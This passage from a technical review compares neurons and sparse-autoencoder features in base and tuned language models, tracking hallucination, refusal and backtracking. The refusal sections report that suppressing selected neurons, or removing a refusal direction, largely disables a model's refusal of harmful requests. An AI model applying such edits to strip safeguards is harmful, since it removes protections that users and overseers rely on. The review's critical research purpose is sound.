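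The evidence from suppression is weaker than the researchers suggest. Setting nine neurons in Gemma to zero lowered its accuracy on 500 trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a difference of about 12 questions. Doing the same to seven neurons in MedGemma lowered its accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, or four to five questions. Both changes were statistically significant compared with no intervention, but the tests didn't compare them with the effect of suppressing random neurons. Suppressing random neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy to 48.2%, more than half the drop seen with the selected neurons. In MedGemma, accuracy rose to 50.4% when random neurons were suppressed, a bigger change than the selected neurons produced.

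Accuracy fell in both models when Cavus and colleagues suppressed these neurons, but it should have risen if the neurons caused hallucination. Accuracy also fell when they doubled the activations. These results look more like mild damage to the model than control over hallucination.

The evidence for an effect on compliance is better. *Current results*, a web page reporting another replication on Gemma 3 4B, includes the random-neuron comparison missing from the original study. Scaling up 38 selected neurons increased how often the model followed misleading context by about 2.1 percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, while scaling up random sets of 38 neurons increased it by an average of 0.02 points. The effect was narrow, since the outcome never changed on 86% of the 1,000 test items.

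### Reading the overlap of 0.231

Cavus and colleagues compared the nine neurons selected in Gemma on TriviaQA with the seven selected in MedGemma on BioASQ. The lists share three of 13 distinct neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.231. Random lists of the same lengths would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. Chance therefore does not explain the overlap, but it is unclear how much of the difference between the lists comes from training.

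| Lists compared | What differs | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma on TriviaQA, repeated | sample of questions | 0.47 |
| Gemma on TriviaQA and on BioASQ | question set | 0.286 |
| Gemma on TriviaQA, MedGemma on BioASQ | question set and model | 0.231 |
| Gemma on BioASQ, MedGemma on BioASQ | model | not reported |

Repeating the selection on one model already produces over half of the turnover, though this test may slightly understate how stable the selection is, because each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. Switching from trivia to biomedical questions within Gemma lowers the overlap to 0.286, with four neurons on both lists. Switching the model as well leaves three shared neurons. The apparent effect of the different training is therefore about one neuron, and a rerun could easily change the count by that much.

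The Jaccard overlap also depends on the length of the lists. The selection in *Current results* used the same model and trivia dataset but returned 38 neurons. Even if those included all nine from Cavus and colleagues, the overlap would be only 9/38, or 0.24. The neuron with the largest weight among the 38 appeared at only three of the nine penalty strengths tested in the replication.

These results don't show that medical training left the neurons unchanged, because with three or four shared neurons, the comparison couldn't detect even a moderately large effect. Comparing the two BioASQ lists would have been more informative, but Cavus and colleagues don't report the overlap, although they had both lists. They also ran the bootstrap only on Gemma, so there is no ceiling for MedGemma. Comparing the BioASQ lists would still be imperfect, because two models with different knowledge would get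 different questions consistently right or wrong and so supply different training examples.

Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is the strongest candidate for a neuron that keeps its role through medical training. The selection returned it in Gemma on both trivia and biomedical (BioASQ) questions, and again in MedGemma on BioASQ. Neuron 3593 in layer 26 also recurred, in Gemma on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and in MedGemma on BioASQ. The third shared neuron, 5754 in layer 29, appeared only in the comparison between models. Cavus and colleagues caution that each may simply represent a cluster of correlated neurons, and they did not test the effect of setting any one of them to zero.

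### How much the subject matters

If changing the questions alters the list this much within one model, a detector may also fail on a new subject even when the model has not been retrained. Across six domains, Vaddi and Vaddi found that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a classifier's training domain to 0.563 outside it. The drop ranged from 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5-mini.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But the six tasks differ in format, which could explain some of the pattern. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. They suggest that both subjects rely on structured reasoning, but these were also the only two tasks with four or five answer options. In Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgments, well below chance.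 Both tasks have two possible answers. If the model answered "yes" too often in one and "no" too often in the other, neurons that track "yes" would predict errors in one task and correct answers in the other.

For factual questions, the loss is probably smaller than their average of 0.22. In Cavus and colleagues' replication, a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on BioASQ's biomedical questions, higher than on trivia. But a classifier that does well on one kind of medical question may do worse on another. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, a probe trained on one set of medical exam questions scored 0.762 on another exam set in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 0.630 on questions about research abstracts.

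Cavus and colleagues fitted a new classifier to each model, so their results don't show whether Gemma's classifier works on MedGemma. To isolate the effect of medical training, they would need to run the same classifier on the same questions in both models. If a hospital instead built a classifier from trivia questions on Gemma and applied it to MedGemma's answers about patients, the change of subject alone could explain a failure.

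### A stable signal and a stable list

Two lists of neurons can detect the same thing without sharing any neurons. In Gemma, the NQ-Open and BioASQ lists had no neurons in common, but Cavus and colleagues found that a classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, but a classifier trained on BioASQ scored only 0.626 on TriviaQA. Correlated neurons would explain the NQ-Open result, because the two lists could contain different neurons from the same clusters. The NQ-Open classifier's cutoff between right and wrong answers transferred less well than its ranking of answers. Its balanced accuracy on BioASQ (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was 0.540, barely better than guessing.

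Changing the prompt can also change which neurons are selected without weakening detection. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked models to think step by step on general-knowledge questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini, while AUROC improved in both models.

Neuron lists can be unstable even without L1 selection. *Readable but Not Controllable* ranked neurons individually by how well each separated right from wrong answers, in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 50 best neurons at one token position had almost no overlap with the 50 best at another (Jaccard values of 0.004 to 0.032). But larger sets of 500 neurons arranged the same examples similarly, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. The paper gives no such score for random neurons, so the similarity may be a general property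 of the layer and not specific to hallucination.

Some evidence suggests that MedGemma's activations as a whole also stayed close to Gemma's. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma to layer 17 of MedGemma. It reconstructed 99.7% of the variance in the activations on both medical and general prompts. They don't report the figure for Gemma. A few very large coordinates can also dominate this measure, so a small but important signal could still have changed.

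A detector requires only a stable signal, so an old detector may still work after an update even if a new selection returns different neurons. Running it on labeled answers from the new model would show whether it does. Suppressing or editing particular neurons also requires a stable list of neurons and evidence that those neurons affect the behavior.

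## Refusal neurons in base and instruction-tuned models

Refusal is a harder test of persistence than hallucination, because a base model readily invents facts but seldom refuses requests. Most of the training for refusal comes later. In May 2026, Herring and colleagues used one method to select neurons in the base and instruct versions of eight Llama and Qwen models, from 1B to 72B parameters. They compared the selected neurons in two base-instruct pairs and found little overlap. Suppressing the selected neurons sharply lowered refusal in all eight instruct models but had much smaller effects in the base models. They conclude that tuning replaces most of the individual neurons and turns an existing ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones into a mechanism for refusing. There is fairly good evidence that a causal role appears after tuning. The turnover is weaker evidence, because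 the neurons selected for unrelated tasks, such as naming capital cities, also changed a great deal.

### How many neurons the lists share

The team ranked neurons by how much their average activation at the last token differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They made similar lists for naming capital cities and for subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" rather than "is" after "the keys"). For Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, they counted how many of the top 200 neurons were the same in the base and instruct versions. They also recorded the share of each list in the last three layers, given below for the base model and then the instruct model.

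| Task | Llama: shared | Llama: last three layers | Qwen: shared | Qwen: last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 17 (8.5%) | 82% / 87% | 28 (14%) | 72.5% / 58% |
| Capital cities | 29 (14.5%) | 89% / 86.5% | 58 (29%) | 61.5% / 68.5% |
| Agreement | 39 (19.5%) | 80.5% / 82.5% | 24 (12%) | 62.5% / 57.5% |

This overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Two random lists of 200 from the 131,072 neurons of Llama-3.2-1B would share about 0.3 of a neuron on average, or about 1.2 if they were as concentrated in the last three layers as the real lists. Even if both lists came entirely from one layer of 8,192 neurons, they would share only about five. For the 396,288 neurons of Qwen2.5-3B, the expected overlap is 0.1, or about 0.5 after accounting for layers.

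The 17 shared neurons in Llama and 28 in Qwen are therefore evidence of continuity between the base and instruct versions. However, most of the 200 neurons on each instruct list, 183 in Llama and 172 in Qwen, are not on the base list.

Herring and colleagues report that, despite this turnover, the spread of refusal neurons over layers is the same before and after tuning. That fits Llama, but in Qwen the share in the last three layers fell by 14.5 points, the largest shift in the table. The concentration in late layers also appears for all three tasks, and the ranking method may partly produce it. A neuron that averages 10 on harmful prompts and 9 on harmless ones outranks one that averages 0.6 and 0, even if the first neuron's activation varies far more from prompt to prompt. If activations are larger in later layers, most of the top-ranked neurons will come from those layers whatever the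 task.

The layer counts cover only these two small models, and the concentration may be weaker in larger ones. *Model Neuroscience*, a web article by the team's organization, Nous Research, plots 200 refusal neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across 15 layers between 11 and 31.

### Whether refusal training caused the turnover

Refusal training may not explain most of the new neurons, because the lists for tasks it doesn't target also changed a lot. In Llama, the refusal list changed the most, but 171 of the 200 capital-city neurons and 161 of the agreement neurons were also new. In Qwen, the agreement list changed slightly more than the refusal list. Base models can presumably choose the right verb form already, so it seems that a model can keep an ability while most of the neurons at the top of such a list change.

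Herring and colleagues also don't report how well two lists from the same model agree, so it's unclear how much overlap to expect even if the neurons kept their role. They used 100 prompts a side to select refusal neurons for their main benchmark test but only eight a side for the other tasks, and they don't specify which set produced the refusal overlap. Eight is very few for ranking 131,072 neurons. If every neuron's activation varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and no neuron responded to harm, the 200 largest differences in average activation would still exceed about 1.6 by chance. With 100 prompts a side, they would exceed only about 0.45. A neuron with a true difference of 1 would therefore nearly always make the top 200 with 100 prompts a side, but usually miss it with eight. However, both versions of the model were presumably given the same prompts, so chance differences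 may put some of the same neurons on both lists and raise the overlap.

Other studies suggest that the ceiling could be almost anywhere, depending on the method:

- *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked neurons by their influence on a model that was stuck repeating itself. When the ranking was repeated on new outputs for the same prompt, the top 100 lists overlapped by about 10% in one model and 20% in another, with no retraining in between.
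- Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the most important 10% of neurons separately for each example of a task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set. For attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the figure was 78–89%.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, repeated SFT and DPO with five random seeds and selected the neurons whose activations differed most between the two stages. The selected sets overlapped by more than 95%.

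None of these figures can serve as the missing ceiling. Herring and colleagues average over prompts, which should give steadier lists than scoring each example separately. The sets in the safety-neuron study were probably easier to reproduce, because they had about 20,000 neurons and the training method only rescaled activations without changing the underlying weights. But if the ceiling for the refusal lists were as low as 20%, an overlap of 14% would mean that tuning had changed rather little.

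How stable a unit looks also depends on its size. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruct models from three families and found that the attention heads that settle conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory were preserved. They expect tools calibrated on base models to transfer to the instruct versions. Li and Subramani's results suggest that heads would look more stable than neurons even if tuning affected both equally, so transfer needs to be tested separately for lists of neurons.

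Prompt format could add to the turnover. Instruct models normally receive a request wrapped in special markers, so the last token is a marker that opens the reply. When a base model is given the bare request, the last token is the user's last word or question mark. Herring and colleagues don't specify the format used during selection. If the format differed between the versions, they measured activations at two different kinds of token, and the lists would differ even if training had changed nothing.

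### The effect of suppressing the neurons

For the causal test, the team selected the top 0.1% of neurons in each model (131 in Llama-3.2-1B and 396 in Qwen2.5-3B) and measured refusal on about 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They report two sets of results for the instruct models, the first with neurons selected using fewer prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of requests refused before and after suppression.

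| Model | Instruct, smaller prompt set | Instruct, 100 prompts a side | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.4 → 20.2 | 90 → 34 | 2.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6 → 26.3 | 84 → 47 | 4.0 → 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 5.1 | 90 → 34 | 4.0 → 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.7 → 12.1 | 86 → 18 | 12.1 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.0 → 26.3 | 93 → 12 | 5.1 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.9 → 34.3 | 90 → 58 | 14.1 → 11.1 |
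| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 → 13.1 | 87 → 2 | 20.2 → 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 → 5.1 | 78 → 8 | 35.4 → 21.2 |

Refusal fell in every instruct model in both sets of results. The abstract reports a reduction of over 50%. This is true throughout the first set, but in the second set the relative drop was only 44% in Llama-3.2-3B and 36% in Qwen2.5-3B.

The two sets also have different baselines: before any intervention, Llama-3.2-1B refused 43.4% of requests in one and 90% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller prompt set used to select the neurons, but the choice of neurons can't affect an unmodified model. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt format or how they counted refusals.

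They counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, a method that can misclassify replies. Compliance rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models, as judged by a language model that assessed whole replies. The phrase count may therefore overstate how much refusal the Llama models lost.

General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the drops, because average scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within one point of the baseline. However, the study has no comparison with random neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues made that comparison when they copied activations from a safety-tuned model into a less safe one. Copying the activations of 20,000 safety neurons made the outputs safer, while copying those of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. This makes it more plausible that the refusal results depend on which neurons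 were selected.

Herring and colleagues report that suppression in the base models changed the content of replies but not the behavior. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, went from repeating a question to starting an answer. They illustrate this with one question in two models.

### Refusal in base models

The effect of suppression is hard to measure in a base model that refuses only 4% of requests. Removing 70% of its refusals, the average reduction in the instruct models, would lower the count by about three requests in 100, too few to distinguish from noise. The base models that refused more often are a better test. Suppression reduced the refusal rate from 35.4% to 21.2% in Qwen2.5-72B and from 12.1% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-70B. Across all eight base models, the average rate fell from 12.1% to 8.1%, a reduction of a third.

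This reduction is smaller than in the instruct models, but it conflicts with the statement that suppression produces no change in base models. It would be more accurate to say that the neurons' role in refusal is much stronger after tuning, and that in the smaller models it is weak or undetectable before tuning.

How often a base model refuses also depends on the format of the request. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) formatted each of 100 requests from the same benchmark as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Three base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. A base model continues the text it receives, and an assistant in such a conversation might plausibly refuse.

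In two of those models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Kissane and colleagues found that the direction that controls refusal in the chat model also controls it in the base model. They conclude that chat tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. In the third, LLaMA 1 7B, suppressing the direction did not stop the base model's refusals, and many of its replies were claims not to know the answer rather than objections to the request.

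The difference may come from the pretraining data. Of the three models, only LLaMA 1 was trained before ChatGPT's release, so the newer two could have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web. Readers of the post noted that Qwen2's developers included instruction data and synthetic text in pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. But Kissane and colleagues later found that Pythia 12B, an older model with a documented training set, refused 13% of the requests, which suggests that some refusal can come from ordinary text. Recent base models may have been trained on examples of assistants refusing, which may be why the Qwen base models in the table above refuse more than Llama models of similar size.

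### New neurons or a new role

Herring and colleagues write that fine-tuning changes function and not structure, but by "structure" they mean the neurons' distribution over layers. They also report that tuning replaced most of the neurons on the list. Because they suppressed a separately selected list in each version, their results don't show that the same neurons took on a new role.

Three further tests would separate the possibilities. Suppressing the neurons on the instruct list in the base model, with prompts it often refuses, would show whether those neurons already affected refusal. Suppressing the neurons on the base list in the instruct model would show whether they had gained an effect. Suppressing only the neurons on both lists would test repurposing most directly. Nous Research names comparing circuits in base and instruct models as future work.

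The selection may also have picked out different kinds of neurons in the two versions. An instruct model is about to refuse at the end of a harmful prompt and about to answer at the end of a harmless one. Late-layer neurons that favor one opening over the other would then show large differences and rank high. In a base model given a bare question, the two kinds of prompt differ mainly in topic. The base list would therefore contain neurons that respond to topics such as crime, while the instruct list would contain neurons that help produce the refusal. This would explain both the turnover and the causal contrast, even if the base model's topic neurons had not changed.

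Experiments with directions give mixed evidence. Du and colleagues found that their truthfulness direction worked equally well before and after tuning, but the refusal direction did not. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's refusal direction had very little similarity to the instruct model's. Adding the instruct model's own direction made that model refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. The base direction worked much better in a model that had received only SFT, where it produced 85 refusals. That model came from another developer's pipeline, so the two results don't come from successive stages of one training run.

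Transfer from tuned models to base models works. Kissane and colleagues made base models, even LLaMA 1, refuse more by adding a chat model's refusal direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues copied activations at selected neurons from the DPO-tuned versions of three models into the base versions, whose outputs became safer on every benchmark. So the later layers of a base model can already turn the right activity into a refusal or a safer reply. The base model seems to lack a strong link from recognizing a harmful request to that activity, and tuning may mostly supply that link. The copying experiment is less direct evidence than the added direction, because copying activations at 20,000 neurons (3–6% of the total) can carry over much of the tuned model's computation.

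The causal role probably appears early in post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that the OLMo models already had a direction affecting refusal after SFT, and that it largely persisted through later stages. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three post-training methods on three models and found that each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other two produced. A result for one instruct model may therefore not hold for another trained from the same base.

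### Comparison with hallucination neurons

Refusal and hallucination signals both exist before tuning, but refusal neurons affect behavior mostly after it. It is unknown whether this is also true of hallucination neurons, because Gao and colleagues scaled those neurons only in instruct models.

Gao and colleagues studied hallucination neurons using readout transfer and weight change, while Herring and colleagues studied refusal neurons using set overlap and a causal test. Because the studies have no test in common, it would be premature to conclude that hallucination neurons persist and refusal neurons don't. A readout built from the instruct model's refusal neurons might transfer well to the base model, since both versions can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Hallucination neurons might show just as much turnover as refusal neurons if researchers selected them separately in each version.

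A list of refusal neurons from a base model is a poor guide to those in the instruct model. A developer who wants to protect refusal by keeping its neurons fixed during later training should select them after post-training and check their effect in the post-trained model. Researchers can more easily study whether an existing component has taken on a new role by using features, because they can apply one dictionary to both models and see where the same feature activates in each.

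## Refusal features that activate in new contexts after tuning

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, applied dictionaries of features learned from base models to the corresponding chat models. They concluded that tuning mostly changes when existing features are active rather than adding new ones, a form of repurposing they call feature drift. They have good evidence that a base model's dictionary can describe most of the activity in the chat version. Their evidence that refusal arose through drift is weaker, because it comes from one 2B model and the selected features account for only about a quarter of the direction that controls refusal. Other researchers have found features that seem to exist only in chat models, though some of these may be old features that are active in new contexts.

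### Why features could be steadier than neurons

A concept usually draws on many neurons, most of which also contribute to other concepts. Suppose neurons A and B both push the residual stream along a direction that represents apology. If tuning weakens B and strengthens C, which pushes the same way, the list of apology neurons changes from A and B to A and C. The direction hasn't changed, so a feature that tracks it stays active on the same text. The turnover that Herring and colleagues found among refusal neurons could therefore have left the underlying concepts in place.

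The autoencoders in *Feature Drift* turn an activation vector $x$ into feature activations $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder scores all the features, and TopK keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results. Training minimizes the squared distance between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features with 100 active at a time. After training, each feature has the same direction whichever model supplies the activations, although the two models may use that direction differently.

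### Using a base model's dictionary on a chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained one autoencoder on base Mistral-7B and another on its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with each autoencoder's reconstruction, and the model predicted text almost equally well with either. Transfer also worked in Qwen 1.5 0.5B. It failed in the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights. It also failed on extremely large activations, which were less than 1% of the total. For Mistral, extra training on 5 million tokens fixed the failure on large activations, whereas training a new autoencoder took 800 million.

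Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the base model processed chat conversations instead of web text, and by another 2–3% when the chat model processed them. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text rather than from tuning. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, and the gap may be larger than that because the chat autoencoders had only a quarter as much training data. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss, which the researchers attribute to conversations in their pretraining data.

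These tests went no deeper than about three-quarters of the way through each model, but most of the refusal neurons on Herring and colleagues' lists were in the last three layers. Transfer may be worse there. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of generating text from left to right, and found that base autoencoders transferred to the instruct version in all of them except the deepest.

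Good reconstruction also doesn't show that two models share the same concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These explained 79% of the variance in real activations, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders. The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two setups, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which is the design used in *Feature Drift*, recovered 43%. A large dictionary can therefore fit a chat model's activations without containing the concepts the model uses.

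### Where the two models' activations diverge

Kissane and colleagues took successful transfer as a sign that base and chat activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. They ran the same web text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on layer depth. They calculated two ratios for these tokens.

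The explained ratio compares the autoencoder's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Suppose the base activation is (4, 0) and the chat activation is (2, 4), a squared distance of 20. If the autoencoder reconstructs the chat activation as (0, 2), its squared error is 8, and the ratio is 0.4. Any value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The measured ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

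The intersection ratio is the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two models at the same token. If each model has 100 active features and they share 40, the ratio is 40/160, or 0.25. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to 18 to 67 shared features out of 100. Two random sets would share an average of 0.15 features.

Both results fit feature drift, but they don't test it strictly. A fixed dictionary can represent a different vector only by changing which features it uses or how strongly, so choosing tokens where the vectors differ already makes a lower overlap likely. A small change in scores can also change which features near the TopK cutoff are kept. Galichin and colleagues don't report the overlap on tokens where the models barely diverged, which would show how much of the turnover comes from these small changes.

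They argue that poor reconstruction can't explain the low overlap, because transfer worsens reconstruction by only 7–9%. But that figure is an average over all tokens, and reconstruction could be much worse on the divergent ones. The explained ratio covers those tokens, but the error it implies depends on how far the vectors diverge. If two vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, their squared distance is $2(1-c)$ times their squared length. A ratio of 0.5 then corresponds to an error of 10% of the squared length when $c$ is 0.9, and 50% when $c$ is 0.5.

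### The refusal features in Gemma-2-2B

For their case study, Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction in a middle layer of the Gemma-2-2B chat model by subtracting its average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then ranked the base dictionary's features by the same kind of difference, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. Only five features appeared in the top 64 of both rankings.

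The two lists share 5 of their 123 distinct features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04, which is about the same as for refusal neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Chance would produce only 0.06 shared features, so there is some continuity, but the features were no more stable than the neurons. The evidence for drift is instead that the chat model's refusal features come from a dictionary learned entirely from the base model. A developer might be able to reuse such a dictionary after tuning but would have to select the refusal features again.

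For each set of 64 features, the team combined the features' directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. They then removed the combined direction while the chat model answered 100 harmful prompts, and used a classifier to judge whether the responses were safe. They also added it while the model answered 100 harmless prompts, and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases.

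| Result | Features selected in the chat model | Features selected in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removal (100% before) | about 10% | about 70% |
| Harmless prompts refused after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Removing the chat set's direction disabled refusal as effectively as removing the true refusal direction. But the cosine between the two directions is 0.51, so the chat set's features account for only 26% of the true direction's squared length (0.51²). The other 74% might come from many more features in the base dictionary, since the cosine was still rising, from 0.44 with 32 features to 0.51 with 64. It might also include features that tuning created, which a base dictionary can't contain. The removal test doesn't rule this out, because removing one part of a mechanism can be enough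 to break it.

The base set matched the refusal direction less closely than the chat set did, so it was likely to have a weaker effect whatever its features represented. This may partly explain the contrast between the two sets. A fairer comparison would use 16 features from the chat set, which reach a cosine of 0.37, close to the base set's 0.34. Galichin and colleagues report successful control by the chat set only with 32 or more features. Removing the base set also had some effect, since about 30 of the 100 harmful prompts then received unsafe answers. The researchers report no comparison with random features.

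Prompt format may also explain part of the contrast, as it may for refusal neurons. The team measured the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, but the base model's at a line break after the bare instruction. If the chat set's features also activate in base Gemma on harmful requests formatted as a conversation, they may have kept their role instead of gaining a new one.

Galichin and colleagues don't describe what their refusal features represent in the base model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a clue from another model, Qwen3-1.7B. It uses a dictionary trained on the base version to break down the instruct model's refusal direction into features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and the word "as", which often opens refusals. Tuning could plausibly have built refusals from these existing styles of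 writing. The dictionary contained no comparable marker for confabulation.

### A backtracking direction that works only after tuning

Galichin and colleagues intervened only on the chat model, so they didn't test whether the features' causal role had changed. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the same intervention before and after tuning. They studied backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. Their reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from base Llama-3.1-8B.

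The team ran both models on solutions written by the reasoning model. In each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither direction had this effect in the base model.

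This is better evidence of repurposing than the refusal case, because the same direction had an effect in one model but not in the other. The direction still explains only part of backtracking. It is present throughout much of the text and doesn't reliably predict when the model will backtrack. Adding random noise also increased the use of "wait", though by less. A base model may have few occasions to write "wait" if it doesn't produce long solutions.

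Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, and their result doesn't hold for every behavior. Du, Li and colleagues started from the same base model and found that its refusal direction had little effect in the instruct version.

### Features that appear only in the chat model

A crosscoder can look for features that a base dictionary would miss, because it learns one dictionary from both models at once. Feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j(x)$ for a given text but a separate direction for each model. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

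$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a feature is useful only for reconstructing the chat model, its direction in the base model should shrink to zero. The paper that introduced crosscoders reported such "chat-only" features and suggested that tuning had created them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features aren't specific to the chat model. The original crosscoders used a sparsity penalty equal to each feature's activation times the summed lengths of its two directions. Suppose a concept has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 in both models. A shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder can also represent the concept with one base-only and one chat-only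 feature, for a penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the shared feature, and the concept may appear new in the chat model. The penalty can also shrink the base direction to zero when a concept is present in the base model but weaker there.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations:

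$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

They calculated $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They then calculated versions of this ratio for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

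They fixed the problem by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of texts. A shared concept now counts once toward that limit if it is a single feature and twice if it is split into a pair, so training favors the single feature. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the check. Several were related to refusal, including one that activates on requests for harmful instructions and another that activates on stereotypes.

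These features also affect the chat model's output. The team added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap with the chat model's normal predictions, while adding the other half closed only 6%. Over full responses, however, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the difference between the models as its features did.

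Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, suggest the simpler method of training an autoencoder on the chat activation minus the base activation. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Galichin and colleagues cite another study that used this method to isolate features involved in refusal.

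### New features or old ones in new contexts

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chat-only feature in a crosscoder can be an old concept that has become active in a new context. Suppose the base model has an apology feature that is active on letters of apology, and tuning makes it active on requests for bomb instructions too, without changing its direction. A crosscoder can't represent this with one feature, because each of its features has the same activation in both models. Ideally it would learn a shared feature for the letters and a chat-only feature for the bomb requests, and both would have the same direction in the chat model.

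Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted. Autoencoders trained on activation differences have the same limitation. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels the apology feature on the letters but leaves it on the bomb requests, where it looks like a new feature. Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, so the two groups may have been describing the same change.

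Comparing feature directions would help to show whether tuning repurposed an existing concept or created a new one. If a chat-only feature points almost the same way as a shared one, tuning has probably repurposed an existing concept. A feature whose direction is hard to build from base features is a better candidate for a new concept, although base dictionaries are incomplete. Dumas and colleagues looked for chat-specific features in a base model's dictionary, and the ones they found were not interpretable, which counts against a simple version of feature drift.

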